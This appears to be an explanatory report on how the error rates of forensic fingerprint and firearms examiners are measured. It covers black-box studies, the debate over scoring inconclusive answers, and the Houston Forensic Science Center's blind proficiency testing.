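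Verification in practice is also less independent than in these studies, because the second examiner often knows the first one's conclusion. Pacheco and colleagues tested a stronger version of this by telling some examiners that two people had already reached a conclusion. These examiners confirmed 3.5 percent of the false matches and 73 percent of the correct ones, compared with 94 percent of correct matches in the ordinary verification trials. The two conditions used different prints, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the extra information.

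### Who took the tests and who ran them

The participants may not have been typical of latent print examiners in the United States. Nobody has a complete list of these examiners, so the FBI's researchers could not draw a random sample. Confident examiners may be more willing to take a test, which would make the measured error rates too low. The 2012 retest provides a little evidence against this. Most of its 72 participants were again volunteers, and in the original study they had a higher rate of wrong exclusions than the other participants (8.8 percent compared with 6.4 percent, with inconclusive answers included in the denominator). This is only one comparison, and there were too few false matches to make a similar one for them.

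The participants also knew that they were taking a test. They may have concentrated harder than they do at work, or chosen "inconclusive" more often to avoid a mistake. On the other hand, their answers were anonymous and did not affect real cases, so some may have taken less care. Ulery and colleagues acknowledged that an ideal study would conceal the test. They thought this might not be feasible for laboratories that handle physical evidence, which would need convincing fake exhibits with a documented history.

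The National Institute of Justice suggests that the first FBI study gives an upper limit on errors in casework, because the researchers deliberately included difficult pairs and left out verification. Leaving out verification probably did raise the measured rate. The argument about difficult pairs is weaker. Most participants who answered a survey thought the prints were representative of casework, and the examiners who made the six false matches rated only two of those comparisons as difficult. In the Miami-Dade study, nobody made a false match on the most difficult prints, because examiners tended to call them inconclusive. Harder prints can therefore produce fewer false matches, and a study with many of them may underestimate the rate on prints that examiners find easy.

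The FBI had an obvious interest in the results of its two studies. Its examiners testify about fingerprints, it paid for at least part of Noblis's work, and its employees were among the authors. Examiners were told in their invitation to the second study that one benefit to society would be to "ensure the continued admissibility of fingerprint evidence in court", which shows that the FBI was not indifferent to the outcome.

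In the first study, a coding system hid the participants' identities from the researchers. The researchers also published results that were embarrassing for examiners, including the high rate of wrong exclusions, and outsiders such as Luby and Kadane have been able to recalculate the rates. The FBI therefore probably did not conceal a large number of errors. The FBI's influence over the choice of prints and participants is harder to rule out, and open data cannot correct for it. A study by people with no stake in fingerprint evidence would help, especially because the three studies differed so much. The only one run without the FBI produced a false positive rate at least ten times as high as either of the others, before any suspected clerical errors were removed.

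## Firearms black-box studies and the dispute over inconclusive answers

PCAST did not find firearms comparison valid in 2016, because only one properly designed black-box study existed. Researchers have since published at least three more. Examiners in these studies rarely declared a false match, but they often answered "inconclusive." In the three studies with published counts, they gave that answer for between a third and two-thirds of the nonmated pairs, compared with 11 to 16 percent in the FBI's fingerprint studies. The error rate therefore depends mostly on how one scores inconclusive answers. For one set of 2,178 comparisons, the false positive rate can be 1 percent or 35 percent, depending on the scoring.

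### How examiners compare bullets and cartridge cases

A cartridge is a metal case that holds the powder, with a bullet at the front. When someone fires a pistol, the firing pin strikes the base of the case, and the explosion drives the case back against the breech face, the metal surface behind it. The pin and the breech face both leave impressions on the case. Spiral grooves in the barrel make the bullet spin, and the raised strips between the grooves scratch its sides.

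The examiner first checks the class characteristics, which the gun's design determines, such as the calibre and the number and width of the grooves. If these differ, the gun did not fire the bullet. If they agree, the examiner puts the crime-scene item and a test shot from the suspect's gun side by side under a comparison microscope and looks for agreement in the fine marks that come from tiny imperfections in an individual gun.

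Under the profession's rule of "sufficient agreement", which PCAST called circular, examiners should in effect declare a match when they are convinced there is one, so two examiners can both follow the rule and still disagree about the same bullet.

Examiners can also choose among three grades of inconclusive answer. Grade A means the fine marks agree somewhat but not enough for a match, grade B means they neither agree nor disagree, and grade C means they disagree somewhat but not enough for an exclusion. Some laboratories forbid examiners to exclude a gun because of its fine marks alone, since wear, dirt or different ammunition can make one gun leave different marks. Examiners there have to answer "inconclusive" about two guns of the same model, however different their marks look.

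### Why closed-set tests flatter examiners

Suppose a test includes three pistols, A, B and C, and a poorly marked bullet from pistol A. An examiner rates the bullet's similarity to test shots from each pistol on a scale of 0 to 100, and gives 30 to A, 25 to B and 10 to C. An examiner who picks the highest score will correctly answer A. This strategy works whenever the true gun is in the test and its test shots look even slightly more like the bullet than the other pistols' do.

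If we remove pistol A, the same strategy picks B, which is a false match. To avoid this error, the examiner has to know that a score of 25 is too low for a match. A closed-set test never checks whether the examiner knows this, although it matters most to a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet.

In such tests, one answer can also help an examiner reach another. An examiner who knows that two bullets came from the same gun also knows that a third must match both or neither. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center, a US military laboratory, compared these tests to a Sudoku puzzle. His centre helped pay for the first open-set study of independent comparisons. Researchers who ran one closed-set test acknowledged that participants could have guessed from the answer sheet, without being told, that the set was closed.

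PCAST compared four closed-set studies with a partly open study by the Miami-Dade police and the open study by the Ames Laboratory. In the Miami-Dade study, two of the 15 samples came from a gun that was not among the options. The rates below leave out inconclusive answers.

| Design | Correct answers | Inconclusive | False positives | False positive rate | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
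| Closed (four studies) | 10,205 | 23 | 2 | 1 in 5,103 | 1 in 1,612 |
| Partly open (Miami-Dade) | 188 | 138 | 4 | 1 in 48 | 1 in 21 |
| Open (Ames Laboratory) | 1,421 | 735 | 22 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The false positive rate was about 80 to 100 times higher when the true gun could be absent than in closed-set studies, where it was always present. The studies used different guns and examiners, so the design may not explain the whole gap. But the closed-set studies used guns made one after another, which should have been particularly hard to tell apart, and their participants still answered "inconclusive" only 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 34 and 42 percent in the other two designs.

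Examiners can also avoid false positives by rarely giving conclusive answers. In a 2005 FBI study that PCAST reviewed, examiners compared 704 nonmated pairs of cartridge cases and made no false matches, but they called 97 percent of the pairs inconclusive, leaving only 18 conclusive answers. Even if those 18 comparisons were independent, the upper confidence bound on the false positive rate among conclusive answers would be 15 percent.

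### Four open-set studies

The Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in Iowa, ran the first of the four studies. *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons* (Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues, 2014) tested 218 examiners with cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger pistols. Each examiner received 15 sets, each with one questioned case and three cases from a known gun. Five sets were mated and ten were nonmated. The researchers asked the examiners not to have colleagues check their answers.

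Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false matches. On average, they wrongly matched four of the ten nonmated sets each of them saw. The other 213 examiners made two false matches in more than 2,100 comparisons. The overall rate of about 1 percent is therefore far lower than the rate for those five examiners and far higher than the rate for the rest.

The Ames Laboratory and the FBI then ran a larger study with bullets as well as cartridge cases. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, report 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners from 41 states. The researchers chose guns and steel ammunition that tend to produce poor or confusing marks. They also varied the share of mated sets between packets so that examiners could not work it out. Ten examiners made all 20 false matches of bullets, and 18 made all 26 false matches of cartridge cases.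 The worst performer on bullets wrongly matched 4 of 18 nonmated sets.

In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) used 28 pistols that had circulated among the public. Half were Berettas, and half were HiPoints, whose marks are easier to compare. The 228 examiners each made eight comparisons, about half of them between cartridge cases fired from the same pistol. They made five false matches, and no examiner made more than one error of any kind.

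In the fourth study, by NIST and Noblis, 49 examiners made 3,156 comparisons of bullets. Hicklin, Parks and colleagues published it in 2024 as *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners*. Some bullets were damaged, as they often are at crime scenes. In some sets, examiners compared two questioned bullets with each other, as they do when the police have not recovered a gun. The researchers advise against summarising their results with an overall rate.

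### Three error rates from the same answers

In the first Ames study, examiners gave 2,178 answers about nonmated sets: 1,421 exclusions, 735 inconclusive answers and 22 false matches. There are three simple ways to turn these into a false positive rate:

- Dropping the inconclusive answers gives 22/1,443, or 1.5 percent. This is PCAST's 1 in 66.
- Counting them as correct gives 22/2,178, or 1.0 percent.
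- Counting them as errors gives (22 + 735)/2,178, or 34.8 percent.

The same calculations for the other two studies with published counts give the following rates.

| Nonmated sets | False matches | Exclusions | Inconclusive | Rate if dropped | Rate if correct | Rate if errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues, cartridge cases | 22 | 1,421 | 735 | 1.5% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 20 | 961 | 1,861 | 2.0% | 0.7% | 66.2% |
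| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 26 | 1,375 | 1,434 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 5 | 572 | 323 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 36.4% |

The FBI/Ames bullet comparisons have a lower false positive rate than the first Ames study if inconclusive answers are counted in the denominator, but a higher rate if they are excluded.

The NIST-Noblis researchers report their rates with three denominators. PRES includes every set presented to an examiner. COMP leaves out sets the examiner judged to have no value for comparison. CALLS also leaves out inconclusive answers, so only matches and exclusions remain. None of the three rates counts an inconclusive answer as an error. For the FBI/Ames bullets, where examiners rejected 36 nonmated sets as unsuitable, the rates would be 20/2,878 (0.7 percent), 20/2,842 (0.7 percent) and 20/981 (2.0 percent).

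### The case for each way of scoring

According to *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, the controversy began to surface in 2019, when Dror and Langenburg complained that nobody could tell whether an examiner's inconclusive answer was justified. Researchers have since proposed nearly every possible way of scoring inconclusive answers.

The case for dropping inconclusive answers is that the error rate should describe the judgments examiners actually made. In a dispute over a handwriting study, Kukucka (2022) argued in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that leaving inconclusive answers in the denominator effectively treats them as correct. Removing them raised that study's false positive rate from 3.1 to 3.6 percent.

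If inconclusive answers are excluded from the calculation, examiners can choose which comparisons count by declining to answer. Guyll and colleagues note that a method that matched one of 100 mated pairs and left the other 99 inconclusive would still have a sensitivity of 100 percent. The US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate to discard unclear results when calculating the accuracy of a medical test.

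Examiners generally want to keep inconclusive answers in the denominator of the error rate without counting them as errors. Monson and colleagues argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, and so cannot have made a false one. A bullet may be damaged by hitting a wall, or a gun may leave hardly any marks, and an honest examiner should then admit to being unsure instead of guessing.

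In *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues added that they don't count inconclusive answers as correct either. Counting them as correct wouldn't change the false positive rate, but it would greatly raise the share of nonmated pairs that examiners get right. In the first Ames study, that share is 65 percent if only exclusions count as right and 99 percent if inconclusive answers do too.

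Critics compare a black-box study to an exam. Faigman (2022), in *The Field of Firearms Forensics is Flawed*, points out that the researchers made the samples themselves and know which gun fired each one, so "I don't know" can't be a correct answer, just as it can't be on a true/false exam. Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, says in Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) that a student who wrote "inconclusive" on her test would not get credit.

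The comparison is a good reason not to count inconclusive answers as successes, but a weaker reason to count every one as an error, because some bullets, like some fingerprints, carry too little detail for anyone to decide.

As a compromise, Dror and Scurich proposed in 2020 that an inconclusive answer count as an error only if the evidence was good enough for a decision. Somebody then has to judge how good the evidence was. A panel of experts could do this, but panels can be wrong. Monson and colleagues cite a palm-print study in which 45 declared matches contradicted a consensus that the prints came from different people, and the consensus was wrong in 36 of them. The statisticians Dorfman and Valliant suggested using a computer algorithm to measure similarity instead. An algorithm would be consistent, but people would still have to choose the measure and the threshold.

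### What the inconclusive answers conceal

Examiners give inconclusive answers far more often for nonmated pairs than for mated ones. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, they called 36 percent of nonmated pairs inconclusive, but only 6.5 percent of mated pairs. Hofmann, Carriquiry and VanderPlas found the same pattern when they reviewed the earlier studies. If a lack of detail were the only reason for inconclusive answers, we might expect the two rates to be about equal.

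Laboratory policy and personal habit explain part of the difference. In the first Ames study, 45 of the 218 examiners called all ten nonmated sets inconclusive, while 96 called none inconclusive. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, 18 percent of examiners called every mated pair a match and every nonmated pair inconclusive. These examiners had sorted the pairs perfectly and were using "inconclusive" to mean "different guns", so scoring them as wrong about every nonmated pair would be unreasonable.

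The label "inconclusive" can still hurt a suspect, because a jury may take it to mean that the comparison provides no evidence either way. Guyll and colleagues calculated that an inconclusive answer was 5.6 times as likely when the samples came from different guns as when they came from the same gun, which makes it evidence in the suspect's favour. They want prosecutors to disclose such answers to the defence.

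Hofmann and her co-authors also calculated error rates with inconclusive answers treated as exclusions, reasoning that in both cases the examiner did not declare a match. This seems right for a jury deciding how much weight to give a declared match, because the likelihood ratio depends only on how often examiners declare one.

In the first Ames study, examiners reported a match for 1,075 of 1,090 mated sets and 22 of 2,178 nonmated sets, so a match was about 98 times as likely for a mated set. PCAST's method drops the inconclusive answers, which lowers this ratio to about 65. The method is more cautious here, but it discards the information that examiners gave inconclusive answers mostly for nonmated sets.

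The ratio of 98 applies to casework only if examiners are as hesitant to declare matches there as they were in the test. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners gave 268 of the 2,842 nonmated bullet sets grade A, the inconclusive grade closest to a match. If they had declared matches in all the grade A cases, the false positive rate would have risen from 0.7 to 10 percent, with the remaining inconclusive answers in the denominator, and the likelihood ratio would have fallen from about 109 to about 8. This is a hypothetical extreme, but it is more relevant than the 66 percent rate that comes from counting even answers that leaned towards exclusion as errors.

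There is some evidence that examiners are more willing to reach a conclusion in casework than in studies, but the comparison is misleading if casework contains more mated pairs. In a 2022 survey by Scurich and colleagues, examiners reported calling about 20 percent of cases inconclusive, whereas Undark reports rates above 50 percent in earlier studies. In the FBI/Ames study, examiners called 20 percent of mated bullet sets inconclusive and 65 percent of nonmated ones, so a caseload consisting almost entirely of mated pairs would produce the survey's figure even if examiners behaved the same way in both settings.

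### Volunteers, missing answers and too few guns

The statisticians' complaints go beyond scoring. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 studies and concluded that all had serious flaws and none could establish the method's validity.

Critics object that the participants were volunteers and that many did not finish. In the first Ames study, 284 examiners enrolled and 218 returned their answers. If the other 66 had wrongly matched 5 percent of their nonmated sets, the overall false positive rate, with inconclusive answers in the denominator, would have been 1.9 percent instead of 1.0 percent. Nobody knows whether those 66 would have done worse than the examiners who finished, and the researchers made no statistical adjustment for their absence.

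The FBI/Ames study has larger gaps. Of the 256 examiners who expressed interest, 173 took part. Cuellar and colleagues cite an analysis by Khan and Carriquiry that found more than 30 percent of the data missing because examiners dropped out or left items unanswered. It also found that the participants were not representative of examiners in general.

Monson and colleagues acknowledge that they used a convenience sample. They say that the rules on human research required informed consent, that they excluded FBI examiners to avoid a conflict of interest, and that some volunteers withdrew before opening a packet because of their workload. These volunteers are therefore less likely to have left because they found the comparisons hard, but this does not explain the missing answers from participants who started. Some participants completed only seven nonmated sets of bullets or cartridge cases,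 while others completed as many as 28.

Monson and colleagues also argue that because their samples were difficult, the measured error rate may be an upper limit for casework. As with fingerprints, that doesn't follow, because examiners can call difficult samples inconclusive. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, four of the five false matches involved the HiPoints, which were the easier guns. Five errors are too few to prove that the gun models differ, but they don't support the upper limit either.

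The small number of guns is a less obvious problem. The FBI/Ames study included thousands of cartridge-case comparisons but only 37 guns, and guns of the same model can differ greatly. Among its 27 Berettas, the share of nonmated comparisons that examiners correctly excluded ranged from 26 to 86 percent, depending on the gun. A study with many comparisons but few guns is therefore much better evidence of how examiners perform on those guns than on others.

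The two Ames studies used a statistical model that lets the error probability vary between examiners but not between guns. For the cartridge cases in the FBI/Ames study, this produced a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.57 percent for the false positive rate. Cuellar and colleagues calculated that an interval allowing for differences between guns would include rates of 18 percent or more.

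A simple calculation shows how the limit can be so high. Thirty-seven guns form only 18 separate pairs. Suppose a few deceptive pairs of guns caused nearly all false matches. If a study tested 18 pairs and found no deceptive ones, the formula for zero errors would give an upper confidence bound of 15 percent on how common such pairs are. But this is a worst case. The calculation by Cuellar and colleagues uses the number of guns, the overall error rate and the study's design, but not how the errors were actually spread among the guns. Monson and colleagues think differences between examiners matter most, although they acknowledge their model omits the effects of gun model and firing order.

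A gun can leave different marks from one shot to the next. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a proficiency test for which a laboratory bought two sets of bullets fired from the same guns. Only one set had marks clear enough for definite conclusions, so examiners who received different sets in effect took different tests. Law and Morris avoided this problem by making plastic casts of cartridge cases, so that everyone could examine almost identical marks.

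Cuellar and colleagues conclude that error rates are unknown and that attributing a bullet to a particular gun has no scientific basis. The first conclusion is fair if it means that nobody can state a reliable rate for casework, but the second goes too far. Even if the true false positive rate for the FBI/Ames cartridge cases were as high as 18 percent, and the sensitivity were the 74 percent that the researchers measured, both with inconclusive answers in the denominator, examiners would still be about four times as likely to report a match for cartridge cases from the same gun as for those from different guns. A match would therefore have some value as evidence, though far too little to support the confident testimony examiners have given.

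Alicia Carriquiry, one of the statisticians who criticise the studies, told Undark that firearms comparison is not junk science and that high-resolution microscopy combined with suitable statistical methods gives good results. She blames the subjective way examiners evaluate the marks.

### Do examiners repeat their answers?

The FBI/Ames researchers also tested how often examiners agreed with themselves (repeatability) and with one another (reproducibility). *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports 5,700 comparisons for repeatability and 5,790 for reproducibility. The researchers considered the results satisfactory because both kinds of agreement occurred more often than they would have by chance.

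Dorfman and Valliant re-analysed these results in 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion. They considered the observed agreement mediocre and argued that beating chance was the wrong standard.

Their objection is sound, because chance agreement can be high when one answer is very common. In the accuracy part of the study, 65 percent of the answers for nonmated bullets were inconclusive and 34 percent were exclusions. Two people who gave answers at random in these proportions would agree 54 percent of the time, so an examiner has to do much better than that to be called consistent.

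Inconsistency is less alarming if examiners waver only between "inconclusive" and the right answer. In the NIST-Noblis study, fewer than 1 percent of the comparisons between examiners' answers had one examiner declaring a match and another an exclusion. No second examiner repeated a false match, but only one to four examiners saw each set, so there were few opportunities to do so. The wavering still matters in court, because one examiner may report a match to the jury where a colleague would have answered "inconclusive."

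### Why one overall rate is misleading

NIST and Noblis convened the Bullet Black Box Working Group to consider what their results meant for casework. Twelve of its 17 members were current or former firearms examiners, and one was Erich Smith, who co-wrote the FBI/Ames study. In *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025), the group unanimously cautions against quoting any rate from the study without specifying the gun, the ammunition and the condition of the bullets.

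Their reason is that an overall rate is an average over the mix of samples the researchers chose. Suppose examiners call 10 percent of bullets from one gun model inconclusive and 60 percent from another. A study with equal numbers of each will report 35 percent, and a study with nine times as many of the first will report 15 percent, even though the examiners perform the same in both.

In the NIST-Noblis study, bullets from Glock 17 pistols with polygonal rifling, which replaces conventional grooves with a smoother barrel profile, produced far more inconclusive and "no value" answers than bullets from conventional barrels. Damaged bullets also produced more inconclusive answers. Examiners almost always excluded bullets of different calibres, and every false match involved two guns with the same calibre and the same number and width of grooves. Researchers could therefore lower their false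 positive rate by adding pairs of different calibres.

Ammunition had its greatest effect on false negatives. Almost all the wrong exclusions came from comparisons of two questioned bullets fired from the same gun, one with a full metal jacket and the other with a hollow point. Testing only one type of ammunition would have missed most of these errors. Many researchers have not reported false negatives. According to Undark, Cuellar found in a 2025 paper that fewer than half of the studies she examined gave both false positive and false negative rates.

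The results also varied between examiners. Two of the 49 made more than half of the false matches, and three made nearly half of the wrong exclusions. Most examiners who made no errors gave more inconclusive answers and fewer correct ones than average, so ranking examiners by error rate alone would reward caution as well as skill. Eighteen examiners never excluded a bullet from a gun of the same model, although their laboratories allowed them to.

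The Bullet Black Box Working Group calls the study exploratory. It was large enough to detect these differences but too small to precisely measure the rate for any particular combination of gun and ammunition. The group wants laboratories to have a second examiner verify every conclusion, including inconclusive ones, partly to find the few examiners who make most of the errors. In the study's background survey, 61 percent of participants said their laboratories required verification for only some conclusions.

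## Blind tests in the Houston crime laboratory

The examiners in the fingerprint and firearms black-box studies all knew they were taking a test. People often behave differently when they know someone is watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Since 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory, has tried to avoid this problem by slipping fake cases into its examiners' ordinary work. PCAST called this test-blind proficiency testing, and in 2016 it hoped that at least large laboratories would widely use it within five years.

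### The trouble with declared tests

Accredited laboratories must test their examiners, and usually buy the tests from a commercial supplier. The packaging and paperwork look nothing like those of police evidence, so everyone knows the samples are tests. The tests also tend to be easy. According to Scurich and Albright in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, the president of the leading supplier, whose remark about easy tests PCAST quoted, has also acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Error rates on the company's firearms tests are generally 1 percent or less, and examiners cite their perfect scores in court.

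The results of a 2023 bullet test were very different. Participants had to decide whether a gun had fired any of four bullets, and it had fired none of them. One bullet came from an obviously different type of gun, and nearly everyone excluded it. The other three came from a single gun that was harder to rule out. On those three, participants made 161 false matches in 840 answers. The false positive rate was 19 percent with inconclusive answers included in the total and 37 percent without them.

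The examiners' professional association investigated and found that some participants had assumed there must be a match somewhere. One had guessed because they mistakenly believed the laboratory no longer allowed inconclusive answers. Knowing about a test can therefore cause false matches as well as excessive caution.

In a 1977 experiment, researchers sent laboratories some samples declared as tests and others disguised as routine submissions. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) report in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* that both false positives and false negatives were more frequent on the disguised samples. Forensic methods have changed a great deal since then, but the result is still some evidence that declared tests understate examiners' error rates.

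### How to fake a case

The Houston laboratory replaced a failed police laboratory in 2014. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes its origins in "a notorious public failure of justice". The laboratory has its own board and is independent of the police, although most of its work comes from the Houston Police Department. A separate Quality Division runs the blind tests and reports directly to senior management.

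The division's staff began by studying real submissions to see how the police packaged evidence and worded their requests. For each fake case, they get a case number from the police records system, take a subject's name from a name-generating website and pick a Houston address from an online map.

The firearms section's managers make the bullets and cartridge cases. They use guns that the police are about to destroy, that belong to staff, or that come from the laboratory's reference collection. If they use more than one gun, they usually mark the items with an ultraviolet pen so they can later tell which gun fired each one.

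For a fingerprint case, staff volunteers leave prints on a smooth surface, sometimes twisting their fingers to distort the prints. The division then dusts the prints, lifts them with tape and sticks them to a police card. The volunteers' known prints are in the local police database under false names. The state and federal databases hold their prints under their real names, so the invented crimes are ones such as burglary and car theft, for which examiners search only the local database.

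Staff take most of the fake evidence to the police property room, where they give it a barcode like any other item. They request an examination in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. Since 2017, the laboratory's computer system has been able to hide from everyone outside the Quality Division that a case is fake. When the examiners finish, the laboratory compares their report with the expected result.

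Blind tests would be much harder to run if examiners dealt directly with the police. An examiner who phoned the detective about a fake case would soon discover that the detective had never heard of it. In Houston, case managers handle communication between the police and the examiners, so examiners have less reason to call. The Quality Division also warns the officer whose name it uses in a fake case. Case managers can also withhold irrelevant information from examiners, such as a suspect's confession, which was one of the remedies for bias proposed after the Madrid error.

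The examiners know that the programme exists, and anyone who suspects a fake can report it and explain why. Those who guess correctly receive a Starbucks gift card, and those who guess wrong pay a dollar, according to Undark. The division uses the explanations to make better fakes. For example, its staff began writing with their non-dominant hands after analysts noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat to be a police officer's.

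By the end of 2018, analysts across the laboratory had recognised 51 of the 901 completed blind cases as tests, or about 6 percent. These included 1 of 107 fingerprint comparison cases and 3 of 25 firearms cases. The fingerprint examiner had noticed the Quality Division's name in the record of who had handled the evidence. One firearms examiner recognised a gun from the reference collection. Another correctly identified a case as fake because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

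The true share of tests that examiners suspected may be higher, because some examiners may not have reported a vague suspicion. But an examiner who cannot tell fake cases from real ones has a reason to treat every case as a possible test.

### The fingerprint results

*Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) covers 376 latent prints in 144 blind cases over about two and a half years. Examiners made no false positives, according to Digital Podcast's summary of a discussion of the paper.

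This result is not directly comparable with the FBI's fingerprint studies, in which examiners judged one pair of prints at a time. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre that funded the research, explains that Houston examiners first decided whether a latent print was good enough to search in the database. If it was, they looked for its source among the candidates the software returned. A single print could therefore involve many nonmated comparisons or none. If each of the 376 prints is treated as an independent test, the upper confidence bound on false matches is 0.8 percent per print, but the tests may not be independent because prints in the same case may well come from the same volunteer.

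Most of these searches also end with a preliminary association rather than a full identification. Examiners do a full confirmation only if someone requests it. By the end of 2018, they had done so in only six blind cases, and they got all six right.

If a search fails, a manager checks whether the volunteer's prints were among the candidates. If they were not, the laboratory counts the case as satisfactory. This is fair to the examiner, who cannot pick a candidate the software did not return, but in a real case the culprit would have gone undetected.

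### The firearms results

In *Blind testing in firearms* (2022), Neuman, Hundl and colleagues describe 51 cases that 11 examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. The examiners made no false matches or wrong exclusions, but they gave a great many inconclusive answers.

| Comparison | Pairs | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, mated | 192 | 83 | 109 (57%) | 0 |
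| Bullets, nonmated | 72 | 13 | 59 (82%) | 0 |
| Cartridge cases, mated | 194 | 184 | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| Cartridge cases, nonmated | 71 | 24 | 47 (66%) | 0 |

Overall, 43 percent of these answers were inconclusive. Neuman and colleagues give 40.3 percent because they include 29 items, mostly bullet fragments, that were unfit for comparison. Examiners excluded bullets only for differences in class characteristics, never for differences in the fine marks.

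Examiners were about 13 times as likely to give an inconclusive answer for cartridge cases from different guns as for cartridge cases from the same gun. For bullets, they were only 1.4 times as likely. A Houston jury that hears "inconclusive" should therefore ask whether the examiner compared bullets or cartridge cases.

Examiners made no false matches in 143 nonmated comparisons, which puts the upper confidence bound on the false positive rate at 2.1 percent. Excluding inconclusive answers leaves only 37 comparisons and raises the bound to 7.8 percent. Both bounds are too low because they are calculated as if the comparisons were independent, but one case contained 41 items, and examiners compared many items with several others.

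The absence of false matches does not show that Houston's examiners are better than those in the declared studies. If their false positive rate were 1 percent, as in the first Ames study with inconclusive answers counted in the denominator, they would have about a 24 percent chance of making no false matches in 143 independent comparisons.

The Houston examiners also answered "inconclusive" more often than the participants in the FBI/Ames study, who did so for 65 percent of nonmated bullets and 51 percent of nonmated cartridge cases. We would expect the opposite if examiners chose "inconclusive" mainly because they knew they were taking a test. But the comparison is weak because Houston deliberately included difficult items, such as bullets from Glocks, which often leave poor marks.

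In Houston, a second examiner also checked every conclusion before the laboratory reported it. This resembles casework more closely than the declared studies do, but the results don't show how often the first examiner was wrong. After the laboratory introduced a policy on disagreements in 2018, it recorded only one disagreement about a comparison in the blind cases. The first examiner had called a comparison of two distorted bullets inconclusive, the second had correctly declared a match, and they settled on "inconclusive".

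The second examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusion. The laboratory also runs some blind verifications, and 8 of the first 40 led the two examiners to discuss a disagreement. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first one's conclusion. In ordinary verification, the second examiner may therefore sometimes agree out of deference to the first.

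The firearms managers who prepare the fake cases also decide whether an inconclusive answer was justified. They accepted all 225 inconclusive answers, so the laboratory's report of no unsatisfactory results depends partly on its own managers' judgment. The count of false matches doesn't depend on that judgment. The researchers left out 12 bullet comparisons because nobody could establish which gun had fired the bullets. The examiners had called all 12 inconclusive, so leaving them out couldn't have concealed a false match.

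### What happens when examiners spot the fake

In 2025, Scurich and several people who had worked on the Houston programme published a new analysis of the firearms data, *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners*. Undark reports that three of the 11 examiners had recognised test items, and that examiners were 43.5 percent more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognised one. If that is a relative increase, it would raise a rate of 40 percent to 57 percent.

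Scurich called the finding "direct proof" that examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested. Dror wrote that the data refuted "the validity of the entire enterprise of the black-box studies" as conducted so far.

Both claims are too strong, because nobody chose at random which fakes the examiners would recognise. A bullet that looks suspiciously clean, or comes from a familiar old gun, may also be easier or harder to compare than the others. The three examiners who spotted fakes may also have been more cautious than their colleagues. A better experiment would tell examiners which cases were fake for a random half of the fakes, then compare their answers on that half with their answers on the other.

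Max Guyll, who led one of the declared studies, told Undark that several problems prevented firm conclusions from the data. Peter Stout, who heads the laboratory and co-wrote the paper, thinks something changes when examiners know about a test, but warns that the programme was built for quality control and had few participants. By March 2026 the journal had opened an investigation in response to concerns about the paper.

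If the effect is real, examiners reach definite conclusions more often in casework than in declared studies, and so have more opportunities to make a false match. But knowing about the test cannot fully explain inconclusive answers, because Houston's examiners gave them for 74 percent of nonmated pairs even though they apparently believed most of the cases were real.

### One laboratory among many

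The Houston results are useful evidence of validity as applied in that laboratory, but they cannot provide a general error rate for firearms comparison. Stout estimates that the United States has about 900 firearms examiners. The 11 in Houston all worked under the same procedures, and six of them had trained at the city's old police laboratory. A laboratory that chooses to run blind tests on its own examiners may also be more careful than most.

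The blind tests are less useful for judging an individual examiner. One examiner made 148 of the comparisons and another made only nine, so a jury would learn very little from the second examiner's clean record.

Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026) shows that the programme was still running in 2025, with a goal of 12 firearms cases for the year. Examiners would have to complete 299 independent nonmated comparisons without a false match to bring the upper confidence bound down to 1 percent. At 12 cases a year, with one such comparison in each, this would take about 25 years.

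Realistic evidence is also difficult to make. Stout told Undark that his staff were still working out how to make bullets look as if they had passed through a person and hit a wall. Police normally enter real cartridge cases in a national ballistics database before sending them to the laboratory, but fake ones have to skip this step.

Materials for the blind tests are mostly cheap. In 2018 the laboratory spent nothing on supplies for fake firearms cases and $20 on supplies for fake fingerprint cases, compared with $2,245 and $6,060 for commercial tests in the same sections. Blood samples for the toxicology section were the main exception, at nearly $29,000. Labour is the larger cost. Five people shared the work, and Hundl and colleagues suggest a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

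Blind tests can also reveal mistakes that have nothing to do with comparing samples. In one mock drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the analysis went ahead without it. The laboratory then added another check. A commercial test kit would probably not have exposed this problem, because it doesn't pass through the normal system for receiving evidence.

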